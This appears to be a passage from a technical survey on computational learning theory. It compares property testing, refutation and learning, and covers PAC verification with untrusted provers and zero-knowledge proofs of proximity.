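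With the paper's unoptimised constants, the proof uses the polynomial instead of ordinary counting only when k exceeds (1/ε)^128, which is 10^128 for ε = 0.1. The result shows how the number of examples grows with k, but it would not help at practical sizes, such as a collection of 10,000 jars.

### Proof and evidence

Beretta and colleagues interpret the difference between the two classes as the difference between proof and evidence. A tester with one-sided error rejects only when it has proof that the input lacks the property, and without queries the brute-force tester is the only one of this kind. A tester with two-sided error may also reject on strong evidence.

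For example, let k = 10,000 and suppose that 300 random examples all have the label 1 and lie at 300 different points. A one-sided tester must accept, because these examples do not prove that f equals 1 on more than 10,000 points. A two-sided tester can reject, because if f equals 1 on at most 10,000 points, the probability of drawing 300 different points that all have the label 1 is at most about 1 percent, whatever the distribution. The evidence is not always this clear, because non-uniform probabilities can hide the size of the support, so a two-sided tester needs about k/log k examples in general.

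For functions with few ones, a tester that can reject on evidence thus needs fewer examples than one that must have proof, by a factor of about log k when ε is constant. The reduction cannot be much larger, because the lower VC dimension of this class equals its VC dimension, and the theorem of Blais and colleagues then gives a lower bound of order k/log k. For juntas, two-sided testing reduces the number of examples by at most a constant factor. Before a two-sided tester can reject, it needs about as many examples as it takes to find a conflict for every set of k variables. The same is true of halfspaces under an unknown distribution, where the consistency tester is also optimal.

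Beretta and colleagues ask for which classes two-sided testers have an advantage, or equivalently, for which classes the brute-force tester is not optimal. They find this more informative than asking whether testing takes fewer examples than learning. Testing juntas takes far fewer examples than learning them, but only because the brute-force tester doesn't learn the function's table. In 2025 they knew of no general principle explaining why finding evidence that a function is outside the class takes fewer examples than proving it for functions with few ones, but not for juntas.

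## When the ability to distinguish gives the ability to learn

The theorem about juntas compares two resource requirements, but it gives no way to extract the relevant variables from a tester's yes-or-no answers. For a different kind of decision, called refutation, however, one can turn an algorithm that only tells labels of one kind from labels of another into an algorithm that predicts the labels of new inputs.

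### Refutation

A refuter for a class receives a list of N inputs with labels 0 or 1. It must tell whether the labels come from a member of the class or from coin tosses. Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning vs. Refutation*, sets two conditions:

- If some member of the class fits the whole list, the refuter answers "fits" with probability at least 2/3.
- If the labels are independent coin tosses, it answers "random" with probability at least 2/3, whatever the inputs are.

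The refuter may give either answer on any other kind of labels, such as those of a function outside the class. The name comes from treating each labelled input as an equation about the unknown member of the class. The refuter must recognise that a system of equations with random right-hand sides has no solution.

A refuter with unlimited time could search the class for a member that fits the examples, so the question is which classes have a fast refuter. Vadhan proved that a class has a polynomial-time refuter exactly when it has a polynomial-time distribution-free learner, which may be improper. A learner that needs m examples gives a refuter that needs O(m), and a refuter that needs N examples gives a learner that needs poly(N).

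It is easy to turn a learner into a refuter. The refuter takes a list of 10m entries, picks m + 1 of them at random with replacement, trains the learner on the first m and uses it to predict the label of the last. It outputs "random" if the prediction is wrong. When some member of the class fits the list, the prediction is wrong at most a third of the time. When the labels are coin tosses, the prediction is no better than a guess unless the last entry was already among the first m, which has probability at most 1/10, so it is wrong at least 45 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure on a longer list separates the two cases. The learner does not have to be proper, so k-term DNFs have a fast refuter even though testing them is NP-hard.

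### From a refuter to a predictor

The other direction uses an argument that Andrew Yao introduced in 1982 to study pseudorandom generators. Let f be a member of the class, and let the inputs come from any distribution. Let p_i be the probability that the refuter answers "fits" when the first i labels are given by f and the other N − i are coin tosses. Then p_N is at least 2/3 and p_0 is at most 1/3, so replacing the coin tosses with f's labels one at a time raises the probability by at least 1/(3N) per step on average.

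To predict f at a new input x, the learner does the following:

1. Pick a random position i from 1 to N.
2. Put labelled examples in the positions before i, x in position i, and further inputs after it. Label x and the later inputs by coin tosses.
3. Run the refuter. If it answers "fits", predict the label that x got from the coin. If it answers "random", predict the opposite.

Let q_i be the probability of "fits" when the label at position i is wrong, the earlier ones are true and the later ones are random. A coin is right half the time, so p_(i−1) = (p_i + q_i)/2. The prediction is correct if the coin is right and the refuter answers "fits", or if the coin is wrong and it answers "random". This has probability

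p_i/2 + (1 − q_i)/2 = 1/2 + (p_i − p_(i−1)).

Averaged over the positions, the prediction is correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(3N). (Vadhan states half this advantage, which is enough for the theorem.)

For example, let the class consist of the two constant functions, and let the refuter output "fits" when all three labels agree. The probabilities p_0 to p_3 are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. At position 1 the learner has no true labels, so it guesses and is correct with probability 1/2. At position 2 it is correct with probability 3/4. At position 3 it is always correct, because the refuter outputs "random" exactly when the coin disagrees with the two true labels. The learner's average probability of being correct over the three positions is 3/4.

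For a larger class the advantage can be tiny, and with N = 1,000 the guarantee is only 50.03 percent. Boosting, which Robert Schapire introduced in 1990, turns such a weak learner into an accurate one. It runs the weak learner many times, under distributions that give more weight to inputs on which earlier hypotheses did badly, and combines the results. This requires the weak learner to work under every distribution, which it does because the refuter has to handle every list of inputs. The final hypothesis combines many runs of the refuter and need not belong to the class.

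So far, researchers have used the link mostly to show that learning is hard. Vadhan's paper simplifies an argument by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz about DNFs with polynomially many terms. They assume that no fast algorithm can tell a long list of random clauses, each an OR of k literals, from a list that some assignment satisfies. They assume this holds for any polynomial list length, given some constant k that may depend on the length. Such a list can be turned into labelled examples, where each input is a group of clauses and a coin flip determines the label. If the label is 1, the group comes from the list, and if it is 0, the group consists of freshly drawn random clauses.

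If the list is random, the two kinds of group look the same, so the labels are coin tosses. If some assignment satisfies the list, it satisfies every group labelled 1 and, when the groups are large enough, almost certainly none labelled 0. The function that outputs 1 exactly when this assignment satisfies the group then fits all the labels. Vadhan shows that one can rewrite such functions as DNFs, so a fast learner for DNFs would give a fast refuter for these lists, contradicting the assumption.

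### Labels that fit only in part

In *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, Kothari and Livni (2017) found a similar equivalence for agnostic learning, where no member of the class has to fit the labels exactly. With labels 1 and −1, a function's correlation with the labels is 1 minus twice its error. The refuter must output "structure" if some member has correlation at least δ with the labels, and "noise" if the labels are coin tosses. For δ = 0.1, it must detect a member that is wrong on 45 percent of the examples.

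From such a refuter, which uses m examples and time T, Kothari and Livni obtain a learner that uses O(m³/ε²) examples and time T·m²/ε², and whose error is within δ + ε of that of the best member of the class. They describe refutation as determining exactly how many examples efficient agnostic learning needs, but this conversion cubes the number.

The proof again mixes true and random labels. It then uses a form of boosting that changes the labels but not the distribution of the inputs. A refuter for one distribution therefore gives a learner for that distribution, whereas Vadhan's theorem needs a refuter that works on all input lists. Kothari and Livni left open what kind of refutation would be equivalent to learning under a single distribution when a member of the class fits the labels exactly.

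*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) extends Vadhan's theorem to agnostic learning, with a stronger form of refutation. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) applies the conversion to learners that check their assumption about the distribution. Such a learner must output a hypothesis if the data pass the check, and any hypothesis it outputs must be nearly optimal. The paper shows that such a learner, even one that makes queries, gives a refuter that uses only random examples. That refuter gives an ordinary learner that makes no queries, so for a given number of examples, queries can't reduce the running time by more than a polynomial factor.

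Refuters can also come from data compression. Once the inputs are known, a description of a circuit of size s reproduces its labels, while N labels chosen by coin toss almost always take about N bits to describe. An algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest fast program for the data will therefore tell the two apart when N is much larger than s. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima used this idea in 2021 to show that if NP problems are easy on average, then agnostic learning of polynomial-size circuits is easy for all efficiently samplable distributions.

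### Truth tables of small circuits

Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova proved a related theorem in 2016. Its test reads the complete truth table of a function. The test must accept the table of every function that a small circuit of some type can compute, reject a large share of all tables, and run in time polynomial in the length of the table. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich call this a natural property. The theorem converts such a test into a learner that makes queries and works under the uniform distribution.

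The main application is to AC0[p], the class of functions computed by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, and gates that check whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by a fixed prime p. Earlier proofs that such circuits cannot compute certain functions contained a suitable test. The resulting learner runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in log n.

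The unknown function f has 2^n values, far too many to give to the test, so the learner uses f to build a much shorter table, with a construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson. The learner takes a random string z of about n² bits and chooses m sets of n positions in it, such that any two sets share at most log2 m positions. Entry j of the table is the value of f on the n bits of z in set j. If f has a small circuit, so does this table, because a circuit can take j, select the right bits of z and compute f on them. The test accepts such tables and rejects many random ones, so the learner can again use its answers to predict some entry i from the entries before it.

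To predict f(x), the learner puts x in the positions of set i and fixes the rest of z. Each earlier entry then depends on at most log2 m bits of x, so it involves at most m different inputs to f. The learner queries f on all these inputs in advance, using fewer than m² queries. Random examples would almost never include them.

This predictor is only slightly better than guessing, and ordinary boosting would require it to work under other distributions. Carmosino and colleagues therefore build the table from a combination of many values of f, chosen so that even a weak predictor for the combination gives an accurate hypothesis for f.

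The running time depends on the largest circuit size the test can recognise. For AC0[p] and a table with m = 2^ℓ entries, this size is about 2^(ℓ^c), where c < 1 is a constant that depends on the depth. This limit must exceed the size of the circuit for the table, which is polynomial in n, so ℓ must be a power of log n and m is quasi-polynomial in n.

In 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* still described this as the only known technique for learning AC0[p]. According to the paper, it is an open question whether random examples could replace the queries, even if the learner is allowed any subexponential running time.

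### When a tester is a refuter

A tester and a refuter both accept labels that come from the class. Kothari and Livni point out that a tester must also reject the labels of every function far from the class, while a refuter only has to reject labels chosen by coin tosses. Their comparison, which suggests that a tester should also be a refuter, allows an input to get a new random label each time it appears. An ordinary tester assumes that each input has a single label, but a refuter also has to handle lists in which repeated inputs may have contradictory labels.

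The following argument deals with this difference. It is an inference from Vadhan's theorem and the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, not a theorem taken from the literature. Let H be a class of Boolean functions with VC dimension v, where v is at most polynomial in n. Suppose that H has a polynomial-time tester that is distribution-free and sample-based, with ε = 0.1 and error probability at most 1/10. A refuter for H can then take a list of N = 20v labelled inputs and proceed as follows:

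1. If some input appears twice with different labels, answer "random".
2. Otherwise, run the tester on entries picked uniformly from the list, as in the NP-hardness proof for k-term DNFs. Answer "fits" if it accepts and "random" if it rejects.

If a member of H fits the list, the list has no contradictions and the tester receives examples labelled by that member, so the tester accepts with probability at least 9/10.

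Now suppose the labels are coin tosses, and let d be the number of different inputs on the list. Each of the N − d repeated entries agrees with the first label of its input with probability 1/2. There are two cases:

- If d is at most N − 3, the labels contain no contradiction with probability at most 1/8. The refuter therefore answers "random" with probability at least 7/8.
- If d is N − 2 or more, the refuter either finds a contradiction or is left with d independent coin tosses on d different inputs. By the lemma, H realises at most (ed/v)^v of their 2^d labellings. The probability that some member of H is wrong on at most a tenth of the list is below 4 percent for every v. Otherwise the labels are 0.1-far from H under the uniform distribution on the list, and the tester rejects with probability at least 9/10.

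In both cases the refuter answers "random" with probability above 2/3. By Vadhan's theorem, H then has a polynomial-time improper learner. The tester may use far fewer examples than the list has entries, or far more, since it can receive an entry more than once. The VC dimension determines how long the list must be for random labels to be far from the class.

Unlike the NP-hardness proof for k-term DNFs, this argument keeps ε constant. So if the assumption about random clauses is true, no fast distribution-free tester can test DNFs with polynomially many terms using only random examples, even for ε = 0.1.

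If a tester makes queries, the argument covers it only when the tester must also accept every function at distance zero from the class. The same restriction applies to the lower bounds derived from support size.

The converse of the argument fails for k-term DNFs, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems in polynomial time. Refutation therefore characterises which classes are efficiently learnable, but not which are efficiently testable. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues suggest extending the work on refutation to characterise which classes are efficiently testable. They also cite a 2025 result for the special case of testers that use a constant number of random examples and a small circuit. Such testers can test a property only if it depends solely on the function's average value on each part of some small partition of the inputs, and a small circuit can compute that partition.

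### What the cheap testers lack

All the testers that are much cheaper than learning lack at least one of the conditions in this argument:

| Class and tester | Conditions that do not hold |
|---|---|
| Functions that equal 1 whenever x1 = 1 | Small VC dimension |
| Functions from trapdoor permutations | Boolean labels |
| Parity functions, with three queries per round | Random examples, unknown distribution |
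| Polynomials of high degree | Boolean labels, random examples, unknown distribution |
| Monotone functions | Small VC dimension, random examples, unknown distribution |
| Bipartite graphs | Small VC dimension, random examples, unknown distribution |
| DNFs with s terms, by implicit learning | Random examples, unknown distribution |
| Unions of k intervals from about √k examples | Unknown distribution |
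| Halfspaces from about √n Gaussian examples | Unknown distribution |

In the first row, if all the inputs on the list have x1 = 0, every possible labeling of them fits some member of the class, so the tester must accept labels chosen by coin toss. The class has no refuter of polynomial size, even with unlimited time.

The trapdoor class shows why the labels must be Boolean. A random guess at a Boolean label is right half the time, so the refuter's answer gives some information about the true label. If the label is a string of n bits, a random guess is almost never right, and the tester rejects nearly every guess without indicating the right string. Replacing the true string with random bits one at a time doesn't help, because the predictor for a later bit needs the earlier bits, which aren't given with a new input.

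For graphs, Goldreich and colleagues observed that no distribution-free tester exists for bipartiteness or for having a large cut. Without queries, even a tester for the uniform distribution needs on the order of √N random examples, where N is the number of vertices.

A tester that lacks only the last condition still gives a weak predictor. The tester for unions of intervals uses N random examples under the uniform distribution, where N is about √k for constant ε. It rejects labels chosen by coin toss, so the mixing argument gives a predictor that is correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(3N). An advantage of this size makes sense because a new point lies within about 1/k of one of √k examples with probability about 1/√k, and then it usually has the same label as that example. The examples give little information about other points. Boosting would need the predictor to work on those points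 too, but the tester's guarantee covers only the uniform distribution, and learning still takes on the order of k examples.

Juntas satisfy all four conditions when k is at most log2 n, because their VC dimension is then polynomial in n. Testing them takes far fewer examples than learning them, which is consistent with the argument because Vadhan's conversion can increase the number of examples by a polynomial factor. The brute-force junta tester is too slow to give a polynomial-time learner, but a polynomial-time tester for juntas with k = log2 n would give one.

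## Checking a hypothesis supplied by an untrusted prover

The tester built from a proper learner uses most of its examples to find a hypothesis and only a few to check it, so someone else could do the learning. A prover is a party that tries to convince a verifier of a claim, and the verifier must be hard to fool even if the prover lies. For example, a large hospital could be the prover and a small clinic the verifier.

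### One party learns and another checks

To convince the verifier that f belongs to a class H, the prover sends a hypothesis h. The verifier then takes two steps:

1. Check that h belongs to H, and reject if it does not.
2. Draw fresh random examples of f, and accept if h agrees with all of them.

If f is in H, an honest prover can send f itself, and the verifier always accepts. If f is ε-far from H, any h in H that the prover sends differs from f with probability above ε, so for ε = 0.1 it agrees with all 11 examples with probability at most about 31 percent. This bound holds even if the prover knows f and has unlimited computing power. The prover must send h before seeing the examples, though, or it could choose h to fit them.

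A prover that has only learned f approximately may send a hypothesis at distance ε/2, so the verifier must allow some disagreements between the hypothesis and the examples, as in the original tester. In both versions, O(1/ε) examples are enough for every class and distribution. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the weaker bound O(1/ε²) for this check.

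A prover helps most with classes that are hard to test. Testing halfspaces under an unknown distribution takes on the order of n/ε random examples, and testing parity functions from uniform random examples takes about n. With a prover that knows f, 11 examples are enough for either class at ε = 0.1. Testing three-term DNFs is NP-hard, but a verifier can quickly read and evaluate a three-term formula. The prover has to find the formula, which is hard unless it already knows one.

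However, the verifier still has to read h, check that it belongs to H, and evaluate it on each example. A message that can name any member of H needs at least log2 |H| bits in the worst case. This is 1,000 bits for parity functions over 1,000 variables, but more than 10^14 bits for monotone functions over 50 variables. Sending a hypothesis therefore doesn't help with testing monotone functions, since a tester without a prover needs only about √n queries for functions over n variables.

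### Proofs of proximity

This protocol is a simple proof of proximity. In such a proof, the verifier accepts inputs that have a property if the prover is honest, and rejects inputs far from the property whatever the prover does. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson proposed using such proofs to check computations delegated to an untrusted server (*Interactive proofs of proximity*, 2013). When the input is the complete table of f, which has N = 2^n values, the verifier's running time must grow more slowly than N. A tester is the special case without a prover, as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out.

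In *Non-interactive proofs of proximity* (2018), Gur and Rothblum studied proofs that consist of a single message shorter than the input. According to *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020), they showed that checking such a proof can take far fewer queries than testing without one.

The class of 2^(N/10) random functions described earlier is an extreme example. A tester must query a constant fraction of all N inputs, but a prover can name a member with N/10 bits, and the verifier then needs only 11 examples. The message is still a tenth as long as the table. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* limits how much shorter it could be. If a verifier needs a proof of p bits and q queries, then a tester without a prover needs at most

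p·N^(1 − 1/O(q²·log²q))

queries. For this class, a verifier that makes a constant number of queries therefore needs a proof whose length is at least some fixed positive power of N.

*Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) adds a prover to distribution-free testers, aiming to verify some properties much faster than a tester could decide them. It requires the messages, queries, examples and running time all to be sublinear in N.

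### Is any other hypothesis much better?

In practice, f may not belong to the class. There may not even be a function f, because two patients with the same record can differ in whether they have the disease. Let err(h) be the probability that h gives the wrong label on a random example, and let opt(H) be the smallest error that members of H can achieve. An agnostic learner must find a hypothesis with

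err(h) ≤ opt(H) + ε.

Suppose a prover sends a 10-junta h that is wrong on 15 percent of patients. The verifier can estimate this error, err(h), to within ε from O(1/ε²) examples. But it can't tell from these examples whether another 10-junta would be wrong on only 2 percent, because opt(H), the lowest error in the class, depends on every 10-junta. A better hypothesis would disprove the claim that h is the best, but a dishonest prover will not send one.

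Goldwasser and colleagues defined PAC verification for this problem. The verifier and the prover exchange messages, and then the verifier either outputs a hypothesis or rejects. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- With the honest prover, the verifier outputs a hypothesis h with err(h) ≤ opt(H) + ε.
- With any other prover, however powerful, it either outputs such a hypothesis or rejects.

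The verifier and the honest prover must both run in polynomial time. A weaker version of the definition allows an error of 2·opt(H) + ε.

### Certificates of loss

To show that opt(H) is large, the prover can point to data on which every hypothesis in H must make mistakes. Suppose each hypothesis predicts a disease in patients whose level of some hormone, between 0 and 1, is at or above a threshold. Suppose also that 10 percent of all patients have the disease and a level below 0.4, and another 10 percent are healthy and have a level above 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 or lower is wrong about all these healthy patients, and a higher threshold is wrong about all these sick ones, so every threshold is wrong for at least 10 percent of patients.

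Goldwasser and colleagues call such evidence a certificate of loss. Some certificate always proves a lower bound of at least half the smallest possible loss. It may not prove more, so the best threshold in the example could be wrong on 20 percent of patients.

Now suppose there are d age groups, each with its own threshold. This class has VC dimension d. For each group, the prover sends two hormone levels and the share of patients it claims are sick and below the lower level. The same share must be healthy and above the higher level. The claimed shares for the d groups add up to a lower bound ℓ on the optimum.

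The certificate divides the patients into 2d + 1 categories, including one for everyone not counted as evidence. The verifier tests whether the share of patients in each category matches the prover's claims. This takes about √d examples, as in the chi-squared check described earlier, whereas estimating all the shares would take on the order of d. The verifier also estimates err(h) and rejects if the estimate is clearly above 2ℓ. When both checks succeed, opt(H) is at least ℓ − ε/4 and err(h) is at most 2ℓ + ε/2, so err(h) is at most 2·opt(H) + ε.

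The verifier uses

O(√d·log d·log(1/δ)/ε^6)

examples. Without a prover, even learning with error 2·opt(H) + ε takes Ω(d/log d) examples for small ε. Testing whether opt(H) is below one constant or above a larger one also takes Ω(d/log d), so the saving really comes from the prover. But at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the verifier needs fewer examples than an agnostic learner's d/ε² only when d exceeds 10^8. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that ε^6 could be improved to ε². The honest prover uses roughly d³ examples, far more than a learner, because its certificate must be accurate enough to pass the test.

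### How much a prover can save

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, verify unions of d intervals without the factor of 2. The prover divides the line into d/ε cells of equal probability and sends the share of each label in each cell. The verifier tests these claims and computes a good union from them. It can ignore where inputs lie within a cell because the 2d endpoints fall in at most 2d cells, which together have probability at most 2ε. Testing the claims about d/ε cells takes about √(d/ε)/ε² examples, and the full bound is

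O(√d·log(1/δ)/ε^2.5).

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 examples, compared with a million for an agnostic learner.

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that, for every class of large VC dimension d, the verifier needs Ω(√d/ε²) examples. Agnostic learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so a prover can at most reduce the dependence on d from linear to square-root. The bound holds even if the hypothesis can lie outside the class and the prover knows the distribution.

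The proof uses d inputs on which the class realises every labelling. If the labels are coin tosses, every hypothesis has error 1/2, and the verifier must accept one when the prover is honest. If the labels are instead slightly biased towards some labelling, a member of the class has error below 1/2, but a dishonest prover can still act as if the labels were coin tosses. The verifier has to detect the bias from its own examples, and it needs about √d/ε² of them because the bias shows only in inputs drawn more than once. The bound does not apply to the simple check at the start of this section, which is allowed to reject whenever f is far from the class.

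For some classes, even this quadratic saving is impossible if the verifier's hypothesis must belong to the class (proper verification). Goldwasser and colleagues show this with a random collection of functions on 2d² points, each equal to 1 on exactly half of the points. The collection has VC dimension O(d·log d), and proper verification takes Ω(d) examples, so for constant ε a prover reduces the number of examples by at most a logarithmic factor.

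In the hard case, every example has the label 1, but the distribution is unknown. If it is uniform on the half of the points where some member f1 of the class equals 1, then f1 has error 0. With far fewer than d examples, the verifier probably sees no point twice, so the data look like samples from the uniform distribution on all 2d² points. A dishonest prover can act as if this were the true distribution, and the verifier will then accept some hypothesis h. The data would look the same if another member f2 replaced f1, so h would need a small error in both cases. But f1 and f2 both equal 1 on at most 3/8 of the points, so the points where f1 or f2 equals 1 make up at least 5/8 of the total. Since h equals 1 on only half of the points, it can't have a small error in both cases.

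An improper verifier avoids this difficulty, because the prover can send the constant function 1. The verifier can then check that this function's error is nearly zero, using a number of examples that doesn't depend on d.

### A prover that makes queries

A prover can also help when the verifier has weaker access to f. Goldwasser and colleagues consider functions for which at most t of the correlations c_S with parity functions are nonzero. Under a standard assumption about learning parity functions from noisy labels, no fast algorithm can learn this class from random examples alone. But if the verifier knew which correlations were large, it could estimate them from uniform random examples. The prover can find the large correlations with queries, but it might not report all of them.

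The verifier therefore runs the search itself, using a known algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, and has the prover answer the queries. It hides some of its own examples among them:

1. Take a small set of random examples, pick a secret position i, and flip bit i in each example's input.
2. Send the prover a random basis for all sums of the resulting strings modulo 2.
3. Have the prover return the value of f on every string obtained by flipping one bit of such a sum.
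4. Reject if an answer contradicts one of the original examples, which reappear when bit i is flipped back.

The prover doesn't know which answers the verifier can check, so if it gives many false answers over many rounds, it will probably be caught. To find every correlation of size at least τ, the verifier uses O((n/τ)·log(n/τ)·log(1/δ)) random examples. For n = 50 and τ = 0.5, it uses 15 examples per round, while the prover answers about 1.6 million queries. The verifier then uses further examples to estimate the correlations on the list, and combines them into a hypothesis. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in n, t, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

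*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses similar spot checks for a different task, estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The prover does most of the computation, and the verifier repeats a small random part of it. This reduces the verifier's work from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², up to factors that depend on δ.

### Checking the result of an algorithm

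Many useful algorithms have no guarantee of coming close to the best member of a class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a version of PAC verification in which the result must be nearly as good as what a chosen algorithm achieves in expectation. One application is to a data analyst who asks for T averages over a population, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. When there are enough possible inputs, answering all the questions accurately takes on the order of √T examples. Checking the answers afterwards takes only O(log T/ε²) examples, because the questions are then fixed. Mutreja and Shafer report that Ngo and Kim independently found the same result and also constructed certificates that anyone can check.

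*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects PAC verification to testing whether every function in some class has nearly the same average under an unknown distribution as under a given one. For each hypothesis h, it uses the function that equals 1 when h gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise. The average of this function is h's error, so if the prover's claimed distribution is close to the true one in this sense, every hypothesis has nearly the same error under both. The verifier can then look for the best hypothesis under the claimed distribution without more data.

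### Convincing a verifier without revealing the function

In the simple protocol, a verifier that accepts also receives a good approximation of f. A hospital may want to prove that its diagnostic rule has some property without revealing the rule. Berman, Rothblum and Vaikuntanathan (2018), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Proximity*, study proofs in which the verifier learns almost nothing beyond the fact that the input has the property and what it could have found by reading a few values itself.

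A zero-knowledge proof for graph colouring, by Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, shows how this can work. Suppose a prover knows a three-colouring of a graph. In each round, the prover randomly swaps the colours and sends the verifier an encrypted colour for every vertex, which the prover can't change later. The verifier picks a random pair of vertices. If an edge joins them, the prover reveals their two colours, and the verifier rejects if they are equal.

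If the graph is ε-far from every three-colourable graph, any colouring with three colours gives the same colour to both ends of an edge for more than an ε fraction of vertex pairs. With ε = 0.1, 11 rounds are enough. An honest prover reveals only two different random colours in each round, so the verifier doesn't learn the colouring. The length of the messages grows in proportion to the number of vertices, while the graph's full description grows with the square of that number.

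Berman and colleagues obtain much more general results, some of which need cryptographic assumptions. Here N is the length of the input:

| Properties | Assumption | Verifier's running time |
|---|---|---|
| Some graph properties, such as a version of bipartiteness for graphs of bounded degree | None | Polynomial in log N |
| Properties decidable by fast parallel algorithms, or in polynomial time with very little memory | One-way functions exist | Roughly √N |
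| All properties in NP | Collision-resistant hash functions exist | Polynomial in log N |

One-way functions generalise the one-way permutations described earlier. A hash function shortens its input, and it is collision-resistant if no fast algorithm can find two inputs with the same output. The proof hides the input only from verifiers with limited computing time if it uses one-way functions, but even from verifiers with unlimited time if it uses collision-resistant hash functions, although a prover with unlimited time could then cheat.

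For a function on 50-bit records, a verifier that runs in time √N would take on the order of 34 million steps, while one that runs in time polynomial in log N would take a number of steps polynomial in 50. Either verifier would be convinced that f is close to having the property, but neither could use the proof to predict the disease in a new patient.

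## Whether testing and learning are a case of judging and doing

The gap between testing and learning suggests an argument that judging is easier than doing:

1. Testing is a form of judging, because the tester decides whether a function is good enough.
2. Learning is a form of doing, because the learner has to produce a function.
3. Testing is often far cheaper than learning.
4. So judging is often far easier than doing.

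Testing is easier than learning for parity functions, monotone functions and several other classes, though most testers for these classes need queries or a known distribution. Halfspaces under an unknown distribution are as hard to test as to learn, and k-term DNFs are easy to learn but hard to test. Even a large gap between testing and learning shows that judging is easier than doing only if testing is a kind of judging and learning is a kind of doing.

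### Copying a function and producing one

A learner has to approximate a particular function that someone else chose. Producing some member of the class is a different task and usually a trivial one. For example, anyone can write down the linear function x1 + x3 without making any queries. With 1,000 variables, testing whether a function is linear takes 33 queries, which is more than producing a linear function takes but fewer than the 1,000 needed to learn one.

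The same is true of other classes with testers that make few queries. The constant 0 is a monotone function and a polynomial of low degree, and a graph without edges is bipartite. In the trapdoor class, testing and learning differ in computing time. Someone who sets up RSA picks two primes and multiplies them to get N. Knowing the primes, they can easily compute how to reverse the permutation, so they can write down a member of the class together with a fast circuit for it. A learner who sees only N and some values has no known way to find such a circuit quickly.

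Judging can be impossible where producing is easy. It takes one line to write a program that halts, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. The programmer can choose a program that obviously halts, while the judge must handle any program. A judge could refuse every program that comes without a proof that it halts, but would then refuse some programs that do halt. A tester can't do this, because it must accept every member of the class.

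### Finding and checking solutions

For NP problems, doing means finding a solution and judging means checking it. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, defines a search problem by a set of pairs (x, y), where y is a valid solution to the instance x. In three-colouring, x is a graph and y gives each vertex one of three colours. A graph with 100 vertices has at most 4,950 edges, so checking a colouring takes at most 4,950 comparisons. There are about 5·10^47 ways to colour the vertices, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a valid colouring of every three-colourable graph.

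The finder may produce any valid colouring, and the checker judges that colouring. Both can read the whole graph, so they differ only in the computing time they need. A tester, by contrast, judges the unknown function f, not the learner's hypothesis. Neither the tester nor the learner can read all of f, and they differ mostly in how many of its values they need, so the gap remains even if both have unlimited time.

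Checking a learner's hypothesis resembles checking a solution more closely than property testing does. If the target function f is the instance and every hypothesis within ε of f is a solution, then the learner finds a solution, and anyone can check it by comparing it with f on fresh examples.

| Comparison | Doing | Judging | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP problems | Find a solution y to x | Check a given y | Computing time |
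| Learning and testing | Approximate f | Decide whether f is in the class or far from it | Mostly the number of values of f |
| Learning and checking a hypothesis | Approximate f | Check whether a given h is close to f | The number of values of f, and often computing time |

Checking a hypothesis takes O(1/ε) examples for every class, while the number needed for distribution-free learning grows with the VC dimension. This gap exists even for halfspaces and k-term DNFs, where property testing has no advantage over learning. For functions, checking hypotheses therefore supports the argument's conclusion in more cases than property testing does.

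For distributions, even this check can take exponentially many samples, as with the coin tosses described earlier. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (2020) therefore concludes that verifying a learner of distributions is generally harder than verifying a learner of functions.

### Membership and correctness

A tester judges only membership in a class, and it can often do so with few queries because of the slack that ε allows. Suppose a linear function over 1,000 bits has its value changed at one random input. The function is no longer linear, but an algorithm can't detect the change unless it queries that input. Without the slack, an algorithm would have to query at least a third of all 2^1000 inputs to answer correctly with probability 2/3 whether or not the function had been changed. A learner is promised that the function is linear, so it needs only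 1,000 queries.

Goldreich gives a similar example with strings of N bits. Deciding exactly whether a string has more ones than zeros takes on the order of N queries, but with slack ε, O(1/ε²) queries are enough.

A function can be in the class and still be the wrong one. Suppose a program should compute x1 + x2 modulo 2 but computes x1 + x3 modulo 2 instead. The function it computes is linear, so it passes every round of the linearity test, but it is wrong on half of all inputs. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish property testing from self-testing, which checks whether a program is close to one fully specified function.

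### Correcting a program that is mostly right

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used their linearity test as part of a method for self-testing. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes the method's two algorithms. The self-tester checks whether a program P computes the intended function f on most inputs. The self-corrector then uses P to compute f at any chosen input with high probability. Neither algorithm may compute f without using P. A second program for f could contain the same mistake as the first, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld required the tester to run faster than any correct program for f.

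For a linear function f of n bits, the method has three steps:

1. Run the linearity test on P many times, and reject if the equation fails too often.
2. To compute a value at x, pick a random r and compute P(x + r) − P(r).
3. Compare some of these corrected values with known values of f, and reject if they differ.

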